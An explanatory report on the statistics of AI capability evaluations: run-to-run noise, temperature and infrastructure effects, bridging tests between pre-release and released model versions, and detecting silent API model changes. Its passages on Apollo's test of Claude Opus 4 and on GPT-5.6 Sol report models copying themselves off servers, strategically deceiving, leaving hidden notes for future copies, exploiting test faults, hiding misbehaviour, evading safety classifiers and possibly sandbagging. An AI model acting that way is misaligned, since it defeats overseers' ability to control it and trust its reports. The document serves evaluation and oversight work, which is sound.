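In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) ran open-weight models ten times on each question in MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They counted an answer as consistent if the model gave it at least nine times. Llama-3-8B-instruct was consistent on 79% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3, but on only 50% at 1.0. Its overall accuracy still had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 points between repetitions, because the changed answers mostly cancelled out over a large number of questions.

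A steady average score doesn't mean that individual answers are reliable. At a temperature of 1.0, two small models had accuracies of 46.2% and 46.5%, but the first answered only 11% of the questions consistently, while the second answered 34% consistently. Larger models were much more consistent. For example, Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on at least 94% of the questions at every temperature.

Agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools, vary more. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each require fixing a reported software problem. They ran each model with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and at two temperatures. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, making 60,000 attempts. For each combination, the best and worst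 of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation of a single run was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies a within-task variance of about 0.11, so the 0.10 in the invented example is realistic for an agent. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with this much noise, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference requires nine runs of each agent, and a one-point difference requires 36. Single runs are therefore weak evidence for a claimed improvement of one or two points.

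Small differences early in a run can decide the outcome. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. One then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that one agent's scores on a business software task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although every run began from the same state. This single case was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how large the spread usually is.

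The number of attempts allowed also changes what a score measures. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average with one of the scaffolds. With five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. A regulator worried about misuse may care most about the 52.9%, since an attacker can keep trying, while the 15.5% is more informative for a company that needs the same task to work every time. The model would fall below a 50% threshold with one attempt at each task, but above it with five attempts if one success were enough.

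### Testing at temperature zero

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, and gives two examples to show why. Both use true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token.

In his first example, the model's probability of answering correctly at temperature 1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the between-task variance is 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if that probability was above one half and always gets it wrong if it was below. This removes the within-task variance but triples the between-task variance to 1/4.

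The total variance per question is 1/4 at both temperatures, so a single run on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points. Repeated runs can reduce this to 2.0 points at temperature 1, but they can't reduce it at temperature zero.

In the second example, the probabilities range from 1/3 to 1. Lowering the temperature to zero raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 and the between-task variance about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The score rises by more than eight points even though the model has not improved. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) wrongly combines the two examples, taking the variances from the first and the scores from the second.

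Miller's argument is strongest for generalized accuracy. If only the questions in the test matter, a single run at temperature zero would measure the first example exactly, while one run at temperature 1 would have an error of 2.9 points. Comparing versions would also take little computation, because any changed answer would be a sign that the system had changed. Miller makes an exception for testers who want to study the model at the lower temperature, which would include a company that uses it at that setting.

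Rounding and batching on the servers leave some randomness even at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues found no reduction in their agents' run-to-run variation at that setting. With one scaffold, Qwen3-32B's standard deviation was 0.7 points at a temperature of 0.6 and 1.2 points at zero.

Their results also confirm that temperature can change the score itself. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at zero. In the tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama-3-8B did better at a lower temperature, with an accuracy of 59.0% at 0.3 and 42.8% at 1.0, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 80.5% at every setting. A tester can't assume that a temperature-zero score is close to the score at the usual setting, or predict which will be higher.

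The main test should therefore use the temperature that users get. If the provider allows temperature zero, a separate set of short questions run at that setting can be an inexpensive way to flag possible changes.

### The machines that run the test

An agent's score can also depend on the tester's own computers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a programming benchmark that recommends how much memory and processing power to use for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six resource limits, from strict enforcement of the recommendations to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

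Part of the effect came from reliability. Under strict limits, the system stopped any program that exceeded its allowance even briefly, and 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. With three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Beyond that point, the extra resources made the tasks easier. Success rose by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6. On one statistics task, some models began by installing large software libraries, which worked under generous limits but ran out of memory under strict ones. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory. The result of comparing the two kinds of model would depend partly on the limits the tester chose.

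The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where giving agents five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. If the within-task variance was about 0.11, as in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.0 point, so the increase could be due to chance. However, Anthropic reports that scores rose consistently with memory.

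Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. It has not measured this effect. A provider can avoid it by reserving hardware for its own tests, but outside evaluators can't easily do that. Anthropic suggests running tests at several times and on several days, and doubting differences of less than 3 points between agents unless their configurations match.

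Spreading runs over several days can make a large difference. Suppose conditions on a given day typically move all of that day's results by 1.5 points. If the tester runs the old version five times on one day and the new version five times on another, the error of the difference rises from 1.4 to 2.5 points, and the detectable shift from 4 to 7 points. Spreading each version's runs over five separate days lowers the detectable shift to 4.8 points. Running the two versions side by side is better still, if the old snapshot is available and the disturbance affects both equally.

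Benchmark developers have started to reduce this source of noise. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave agents eight hours for every task, which led to fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. Its new version numbers also show which old results remain usable. Testers have to rerun the models when the first number changes, but only have to regrade the saved answers when the second changes. When the third changes, they can reuse the old scores.

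### What to report with a score

A single-run score can mislead even when the tester has done everything else correctly. Suppose model X's true rate on the 200 tasks is 51%, so the stricter duties should apply. With the variances above, one run has a 29% chance of producing fewer than 100 passes. If the provider runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to 82%. The average of all five runs would fall below the threshold only 15% of the time. A regulator therefore needs to know how many times the provider ran the test and how it chose which runs to report.

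Analysis choices can matter as much as the choice of run. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight open models by how consistently they extracted the same structure from a prompt, then audited his own ranking. When he resampled the prompts, the lowest-ranked model stayed last 99% of the time, but the top model stayed first only 68% of the time. Two reasonable ways of combining repeated measurements gave different results for four of the eight models and overall figures 7 points apart. He recommends publishing the raw results of every run and the date of measurement. Four of the eight endpoints disappeared within ten weeks, so nobody can repeat the original study in full.

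The table below is an invented uncertainty statement for the version of model X before the update. It would accompany the configuration record.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Probability of passing in one attempt, averaged over the tasks |
| Tasks and runs | 200 unrelated tasks, version 1.2; five runs of each |
| Dates | One run a day, 12 to 16 October 2026 |
| Passes in each run | 104, 109, 106, 103, 108 |
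| Score | 53.0% |
| Variance | 0.15 between tasks, 0.10 within tasks |
| 95% interval for these tasks | 51.0% to 55.0% |
| 95% interval for all tasks of this kind | 47.3% to 58.7% |
| Smallest change detectable with 80% power | About 4 points, with five runs of another version on the same tasks |
| Test machines | Three times the recommended memory; eight-hour limit |
| Infrastructure errors | 6 of 1,000 attempts, all repeated under a rule set in advance |
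| Runs left out | None |
| Analysis | Method fixed before testing; normal approximation, using the average for each task |
| Saved results | Every answer and score, available to the regulator |

The tester can use the daily scores to check roughly for disturbances that the formula omits. Randomness within tasks alone should give single-run scores a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and these five have a standard deviation of 1.3. They show no sign that conditions differed between days, although only a large difference would show up in five runs. If the scores had ranged from 45% to 60%, the tester would have needed to look for a fault or an update before averaging them.

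## Testing before release and carrying the result to the released model

Comparing two versions of a model requires access to both. Outside evaluators often test a pre-release snapshot and finish before the public version exists, so someone has to show afterwards that their results still hold for the released model.

### Why evaluators test unreleased versions

Results from outside testers often appear on the day of a launch. METR, a research non-profit that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks on their own, dates its report on o3 to 16 April 2025 and its report on GPT-5 to 7 August 2025, the days OpenAI released those models. Testing has to start well before the launch because a full evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The roughly 1,000 runs, six for each task, should in theory finish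 in about a day, but the software breaks, tasks need repairs, and staff have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

The developer may still be training the model while it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests on several snapshots from different points in training. Anthropic's specialists passed their findings to the fine-tuning team so that it could improve later versions. When a test uncovers a problem, the developer may therefore change the model and make the test result out of date.

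However, late training doesn't always change a model's behaviour much. In some tests, Claude Opus 4 continued an attempt to copy itself from Anthropic's servers once it believed one was already under way. Anthropic added targeted measures against this only very late in training, and says the behaviour is still largely present in the final model. An earlier result may therefore still hold after further training, though the training is a reason to check it.

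### Versions without safeguards

Evaluators also ask for some unreleased versions. A "helpful-only" version has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or has had that training removed, so it shows roughly what an attacker could get from the model after defeating its safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues add that evaluators can measure how much the safeguards achieve by comparing versions with and without them.

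For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint (snapshot) and a "railfree" version, which the name suggests had no guardrails. Providing both is good practice because the railfree version shows the upper limit of capability and the final checkpoint is the model OpenAI was about to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a similar pair of results from a test of automated influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of running an operation by itself, and the fully trained model refused the tasks.

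A version without safeguards doesn't always score highest. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), cites two chemical and biological tests in which an OpenAI model scored better with its safety measures than without them. The training that removes refusals can also damage other abilities, so evaluators who want the upper limit of a model's abilities should test both versions.

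For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic went further and gave its decision-makers the scores of every snapshot it had tested, because some snapshots did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or autonomous work. This is cautious, but chance biases the highest of several scores upwards. In the invented 200-task test, a single run has a random error of about 2.2 points on a fixed set of tasks. If five snapshots had the same true rate, the best of their scores would average about 2.6 points above it.

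Evaluators who test a helpful-only version know how it differs from the public model and can say so in the report. If the tested version differs from the public one by accident, they may not know that it differs, or whether the difference raises or lowers the score.

### OpenAI's o3 preview

In December 2024, OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that develops reasoning benchmarks, to announce the results of a new model, o3. The foundation's ARC-AGI-1 benchmark consists of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that o3 scored 75.7% on a semi-private set of tasks, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI released o3 four months later, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported much lower scores for the released model.

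| Version | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | Low compute | 76% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | High compute | 88% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |

Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 76% and 53%. On 100 tasks, the gap has a standard error of at most about 6.6 points, so it is about 3.5 standard errors wide. The released model returned no answer on seven tasks at medium effort, and ARC Prize marked these as wrong, but even solving all seven would have raised its score only to 60%.

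OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize lists four other differences. The released o3 could process images, was tuned for chat and other products, and had less computation available for each answer. OpenAI had also included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training, but did not train the released o3 directly on the benchmark. Because all of these changed together, nobody can tell from the scores how much each contributed.

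The settings don't match either, because "low compute" for the preview and "low" effort for the released model are on different scales. The closest match to the preview's high-compute run might have been the released model at high effort, but it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, with 82% accuracy, and the tasks that came back first tended to be easier. Its score on all 100 tasks could have been anywhere from about 30%, if it had failed all the others, to about 93%, if it had solved them all. ARC Prize was right to leave the result off its leaderboard.

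ARC Prize labelled the versions clearly and added a correction to its original post on the day of the release. Anyone who relied on the December figures before then would have expected far better results than customers got. If a regulator had set a threshold of 60%, the preview would have exceeded it, but the released model would not have exceeded it at the settings that gave usable results.

### Apollo Research's test of Claude Opus 4

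Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, and the snapshot looked more dangerous than Anthropic believed the final model to be. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests the snapshot fabricated legal documents, tried to write self-spreading programs and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic.

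Anthropic agreed that the rise in such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7 was highly concerning. It attributed most of the rise to a fault in the snapshot, which followed harmful instructions in a system prompt far too readily. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary assistant's prompt. Anthropic worked on the fault after Apollo had finished testing.

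The company then released Claude Opus 4 without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It wrote that it believed, mainly on the basis of its own automated audits, that the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models in such scenarios. The audits are some evidence for this because they covered similar situations. But Apollo's alarming result and the company's reassuring one came from different tests on different snapshots. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it strange not to hire Apollo again for the final version. The commenter still praised the system card overall and thought companies that admit no such risks were far worse.

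Repeating even some of Apollo's scenarios on the final model would have addressed the question directly. If the fault had caused the deception and Anthropic had fixed it, the rate should have fallen sharply, and a sharp fall takes few runs to detect.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, UK AISI reported on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

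UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a different simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, partners with access to Mythos Preview also received the newer checkpoint, so their model changed while its name stayed the same.

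The rise from three successes to six looks large, but it could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, takes the nine successes in twenty attempts as given and asks how often they would split at least this unevenly between two equally good versions:

p = 2 × Σ_{k=0..3} C(10, k) · C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9) = 2 × 31,060 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Two identical versions would produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time. "Cooling Tower" adds only a little evidence. Even if the older checkpoint had failed all ten attempts there, identical versions would produce a gap at least as large as the resulting one 21% of the time.

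UK AISI describes the newer checkpoint's cyber results as stronger overall, and concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. That is probably right, but the scores of 3 and 6 are weak evidence for it. UK AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, and one attempt may use up to 100 million tokens.

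With ten attempts per version, the approximate 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from −12 to +72 percentage points. The results are compatible with no improvement or a very large one, so the large p-value also doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally capable.

METR's chart of model capabilities labels its entry "Claude Mythos Preview (early)". Readers can tell from "early" that they shouldn't apply the measurement to later checkpoints, but not which snapshot it came from.

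### What developers disclose about tested versions

Disclosure has become more systematic. The Claude Opus 5 system card, dated 24 July 2026, states that all results come from the final snapshot, with safeguards, unless otherwise specified. Readers can therefore tell which snapshot produced most of the scores, as long as Anthropic marked every exception. But Anthropic bases its decisions about catastrophic risk on more than those scores, including trends across earlier snapshots.

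Results are hard to interpret when a developer pools them across several snapshots. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a check for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The company drew 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. A model graded the transcripts, and researchers reviewed those it flagged and found no explicit sandbagging.

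If the check would have caught every case of sandbagging, finding none in 1,000 transcripts means the true rate across the mixture is probably below 0.3%. But if each of the four snapshots supplied 250 transcripts, the same calculation for the final snapshot alone gives a limit of 1.2%, so the deployed model could have sandbagged four times as often as the pooled figure suggests.

*STREAM* sets out what a report should say about versions. McCaslin and colleagues developed the standard in consultation with 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They wrote it for tests of chemical and biological capabilities but expect much of it to apply to tests in other areas. It grades how clearly a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are.

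Item 3(i) concerns the model version. To meet the minimum, a report must state which versions the tester used, whether any was identical to the deployed one, and whether each had the full safeguards, reduced ones or almost none. It must also label every evaluation with its version. If the tester used only earlier or alternative versions, the report must estimate how their capability differs from the deployed model's to earn full credit. A sample text for a fictional model gives the exact date and time of each version and states which one the company released.

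The estimate can be very rough. McCaslin and colleagues write that no well-established method exists, and accept even a brief qualitative description. Anthropic would arguably get full credit under this rule for its reporting of Apollo's test, because the system card identifies the early snapshot, states that the final one was not given the same tests, and includes an opinion about the difference. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would need more. *STREAM* also mentions the better option of running both versions on the same benchmark and comparing their scores.

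### The bridging test

A bridging test is a smaller repeat test that shows whether a result for one version holds for another. It is most useful when the original evaluation took a lot of work. Suppose evaluators receive a snapshot of the invented model X three weeks before launch. They run the automated 200-task test on it, and specialists spend two weeks studying whether the model could help an attacker. After launch, repeating the specialists' work would take another two weeks, but repeating the automated test is much quicker. If the snapshot and the released model get nearly the same score, the specialists' findings are more likely to hold for the released model too.

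An equivalence test is the right way to show that two versions are close enough to be treated as the same. The tester first sets a margin, the largest change that would not matter, then starts from the assumption that the versions differ by at least that much and has to show that the true change is smaller. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it starts from the assumption that the versions are the same, so a careless test with few runs will usually "pass".

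Let D be the released model's score minus the pre-release snapshot's score, SE the standard error of D, and M the margin. The versions count as equivalent if

|D| + 1.645 × SE < M

Using 1.645 gives a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a model whose true change is exactly at the margin. The condition is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval for the change to fall between −M and +M.

For five runs of each version on the 200 tasks, the formula for comparing versions gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. For a 5-point margin, the observed difference must be below 5 − 1.645 × 1.4 ≈ 2.7 points. The table shows how the two kinds of test behave with other numbers of runs.

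| Runs of each version | Standard error of the difference | Significance test finds no change if the difference is below | Equivalence test passes if the difference is below | Chance that an unchanged model passes the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 6.2 points | Never passes | 0% |
| 2 | 2.2 points | 4.4 points | 1.3 points | 45% |
| 5 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points | 2.7 points | 94% |
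| 10 | 1.0 point | 2.0 points | 3.4 points | Over 99% |

A provider that wants a result of "no significant difference" has the best chance of getting it by running the test only once. The equivalence rule gives the provider a reason to run the test more times, because better data make it easier for an unchanged model to pass.

Both tests can give a positive result. With ten runs of each version, a 2.5-point drop would be statistically significant and within the margin, so the model has changed, but by too little to matter. A 4-point drop with five runs would have a 90% interval from −6.3 to −1.7 points. The model has probably changed, and the evaluators can't rule out that the change exceeds the margin. More runs might settle the question. If they don't, the evaluators should repeat the full evaluation on the released model.

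### Choosing the margin and the tasks

The margin should depend on the decision. If the pre-release snapshot's true rate could be as high as 47% and stricter duties start at 50%, a 5-point margin is too wide, because the released model could stay within it and still cross the threshold. The regulator could accept a margin of at most 3 points.

For a dangerous capability, only an increase is a problem, so the tester can drop the lower limit and require D + 1.645 × SE < M. With a 3-point margin and seven runs of each version, an unchanged model would pass about 80% of the time. For refusals of harmful requests, the tester must instead rule out a decrease. The tester should write down the margin, the direction and the number of runs before seeing any result from the released model.

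Testers also have to decide which tasks to repeat. If they repeat only tasks that the early snapshot passed, the released model will tend to look worse even if nothing has changed, because some of those passes were lucky. With the variances of the invented test, tasks that a model passed once have an average pass probability of 80%, so a repeat would show a drop of 20 points. Choosing tasks at random avoids this, and so does running both versions again on whatever tasks the testers choose.

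Using fewer tasks saves fewer attempts than it seems to. Sixty tasks run five times on each version give a standard error of 2.6 points, and an unchanged model would pass the equivalence test only about 23% of the time. To match the precision of the full test, the evaluators would need to run each task 17 times on each version, which is 1,020 attempts per version compared with 1,000 in the full test. A subset is worthwhile when the tasks take a lot of work to set up or mark by hand.

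A small subset gives even weaker evidence if late training affected some tasks more than others and the regulator wants a conclusion about all tasks of that kind. If the changes vary across tasks as much as in the earlier before-and-after example, the standard error for 200 tasks and five runs rises to 2.1 points, so the observed difference has to be below 1.5 points to meet a 5-point margin. With 60 tasks and 17 runs, the standard error is 3.2 points, and no result could meet that margin.

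The tasks must also be hard enough to show improvement. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in UK AISI's narrow cyber suite every time, so a more capable checkpoint could not have scored higher on them. METR warns that its results are unreliable for models that can handle tasks longer than 16 hours. This is why McCaslin and colleagues suggest a benchmark on which the models do not already score near the maximum.

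Keeping test questions secret is also difficult. Bucknall and colleagues explain that a model's owner can log questions that evaluators send through its interface, and could then use them in training. They say this is one reason OpenAI's o3 took ARC Prize's semi-private test rather than the fully private one. A developer that is still training its model could train on the questions between the first test and the launch, even by accident.

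The provider could see the tasks used in pre-release testing, so evaluators can hold half of them back until after the launch. They would then run both halves on the pre-release and released versions. If the released model improved only on the half the provider could already have seen, exposure to the tasks would be a more likely explanation than greater ability.

Scoring also has to stay the same. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited faults in the tests. Counting those attempts as failures, METR estimated that the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about 11 hours. The estimate rose above 270 hours when the attempts were counted as successes. If evaluators changed this rule between the pre-release test and the bridging test, their estimate could change enormously even if the model had stayed the same.

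### Who should run it and when

The provider has every snapshot, so it can run a bridging test before anyone else. It should do this after choosing the version to release, while a bad result could still delay the launch. The invented test would need about 1,000 attempts with each version, about the number of runs in one METR evaluation. In theory that takes a day for each version, though METR's experience suggests allowing longer.

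The provider also has an interest in the outcome, so an outside evaluator should repeat the test after the launch. The evaluator would run two models side by side: the released model through an ordinary account, and the pre-release snapshot through its earlier access. This requires the provider to keep the snapshot available for at least a few weeks after the launch.

The evaluator also needs the right to publish the result. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it. But it notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator could require the parties to agree before testing that the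 evaluator may publish the difference and its interval, whatever they are.

Outsiders cannot fully check whether a result applies to the released model if the original test used a version without safeguards (a "helpful-only" version). The public model has safeguards, so comparing it with an early helpful-only snapshot would mix the effect of late training with the effect of the safeguards. The provider has to make a second helpful-only version from the released weights. Evaluators can then compare it with the first to see whether the upper limit of capability has changed.

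### What a bridging test leaves open

A bridging test covers only the abilities and behaviour it measures. The early and final snapshots of Claude Opus 4 might have scored nearly the same on a bridging test of programming problems, even though Anthropic believed it had greatly reduced the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions. To carry over a result about deception, evaluators need a bridging test that includes deception. The specialists' findings about model X carry over only if the 200 tasks draw on the skills an attacker would use, and the evaluators should explain why they think the tasks do.

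Testing will usually miss rare behaviour. When Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 inside the company, fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. At a rate of 0.01%, a test of 1,000 responses would have only about a 10% chance of including even one case, so the rate could double or triple between snapshots without anyone noticing.

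An improvement in behaviour can also be ambiguous. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly and sometimes hid its misbehaviour, but took some comfort in OpenAI having detected this. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because training might have taught the model to avoid detection. METR argues that evaluators can't settle this with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. The same doubt would have applied if the final Claude Opus 4 had passed Apollo's scenarios.

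## Detecting a change from outside

A bridging test shows that a result holds for the released model on the day of the test. Providers don't announce every later change, so outsiders who rely on the result have to check for changes themselves. They can do this with an ordinary account by comparing the model's current answers with answers they saved at the time of the evaluation.

Let P be the distribution of answers to a fixed set of prompts during the evaluation, and Q the distribution now. The tester can't see either distribution, only samples from each. A two-sample test assumes that P and Q are the same and calculates the probability that chance alone would make the samples differ at least as much as they do. The tester raises an alarm if this probability, called the p-value, is below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%. The test's power is the probability of an alarm when P and Q differ.

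Comparing scores is a crude way to detect a change, because it reduces each answer to a pass or a fail. Testers can detect smaller changes by using more of the information in each answer.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text of the answers. They used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and typically collected ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt from each source. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the method counts the positions where both have the same token. It then calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

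MMD = (average matches within P) + (average matches within Q) − 2 × (average matches between P and Q)

Suppose every answer is a single token. The old model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, and the new one 60% and 40%. Two answers from the old model match with probability 0.68, two from the new model with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. The distance between the models is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero if the models were identical.

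The tester can use a permutation test to check whether a distance could be due to chance. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, then repeats the split many times. The p-value is the share of splits that give a distance at least as large as the original distance.

With ten answers per prompt, the method had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked (watermarking biases word choice so that the text can be recognised later). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It had more than 50% power against a model after only 42 steps of fine-tuning, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning a model on one subject therefore tends to change its answers on others, so a monitor can detect the change with unrelated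 prompts.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A test at the 5% level would flag only one or two of 31 faithful endpoints by chance, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. Some endpoints' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than a different model's would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The study compared endpoints with published weights, so it did not measure whether any endpoint had changed over time. Outsiders have no published weights for a closed model, so they can only compare an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones.

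### Tracking log probabilities

The survey of 189 endpoints by Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities instead of text. Their basic test sends the same one-letter prompt ten times in each period and asks for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. If a token is missing from one response, the method gives it the lowest log probability in that response, because its true value can't be higher. It then averages each token's log probability over the ten requests and compares the averages:

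S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here n is the number of different tokens, and a_i and b_i are token i's average log probabilities before and after. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.53 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, S is (0.03 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.065. Rounding and batching make log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so a permutation test is used to check whether 0.065 is unusual for this endpoint.

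Comparing log probabilities can reveal a small change with far fewer requests than comparing the chosen tokens. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 50% to 51%. A tester who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 39,000 answers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level. The same update shifts the token's log probability by about 0.02. If the ordinary fluctuation is also about 0.02, a tester who sees log probabilities needs only 16 requests from each period.

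Chauvin and colleagues also built TinyChange, a benchmark of small changes. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, made by fine-tuning the model, deleting some weights or adding random noise. They measured detection performance by AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1.

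Log probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a method that compares accuracy on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. The 95% intervals for log probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap widely, so the benchmark doesn't show that log probability tracking detects changes more accurately than the algebra questions do. However, at GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling would cost only $0.14 for log probability tracking, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for the algebra questions.

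### Prompts on the border between two answers

Many endpoints don't return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from the chosen tokens alone by picking prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied for most probable. They call such prompts border inputs and the method B3IT.

The sensitivity comes from low temperature. Suppose only two tokens matter, and the first has probability p. If an update moves the gap between their logits by a small amount δ at temperature T, the probability changes by about p(1 − p)δ/T. The random variation in a single draw has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the change by the variation gives the strength of the signal:

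signal / noise ≈ √(p(1 − p)) × δ / T

When two tokens are exactly tied, p stays at one half as the temperature falls, so the ratio grows without limit. Otherwise, p approaches 1, and p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/T grows, so the ratio falls to zero. For example, if an update moves the gap between two tied tokens by 0.01, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.25% at temperature 1, but to 73% at 0.01 and more than 99.9% at 0.001.

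Exact ties should almost never occur, but limited numerical precision creates them, and rounding differences between batches change which token is chosen in a near tie at temperature zero. Border inputs are therefore easy to find because of the same variation that makes single answers hard to reproduce. B3IT sends many random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each of these prompts 50 times as a reference. To check for a change, it samples them again and compares the token frequencies with the reference.

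The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if a token appears in only one of the two sets of samples. With only three new samples, this rule gives too many false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, all three samples will be the same 25% of the time. With five such prompts, at least one would raise a false alarm 76% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average the differences in frequency over five prompts and raise an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. With three samples of each prompt, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange, at $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at a similar cost.

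Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 live endpoints covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. Their monitoring trial used an earlier set of 93 endpoints, 53 of which had border inputs. They checked those 53 once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched a public notice that the host Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion weights to a different model with 14 billion on 29 January. The causes of the other seven are unconfirmed, though two may be related to a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model.

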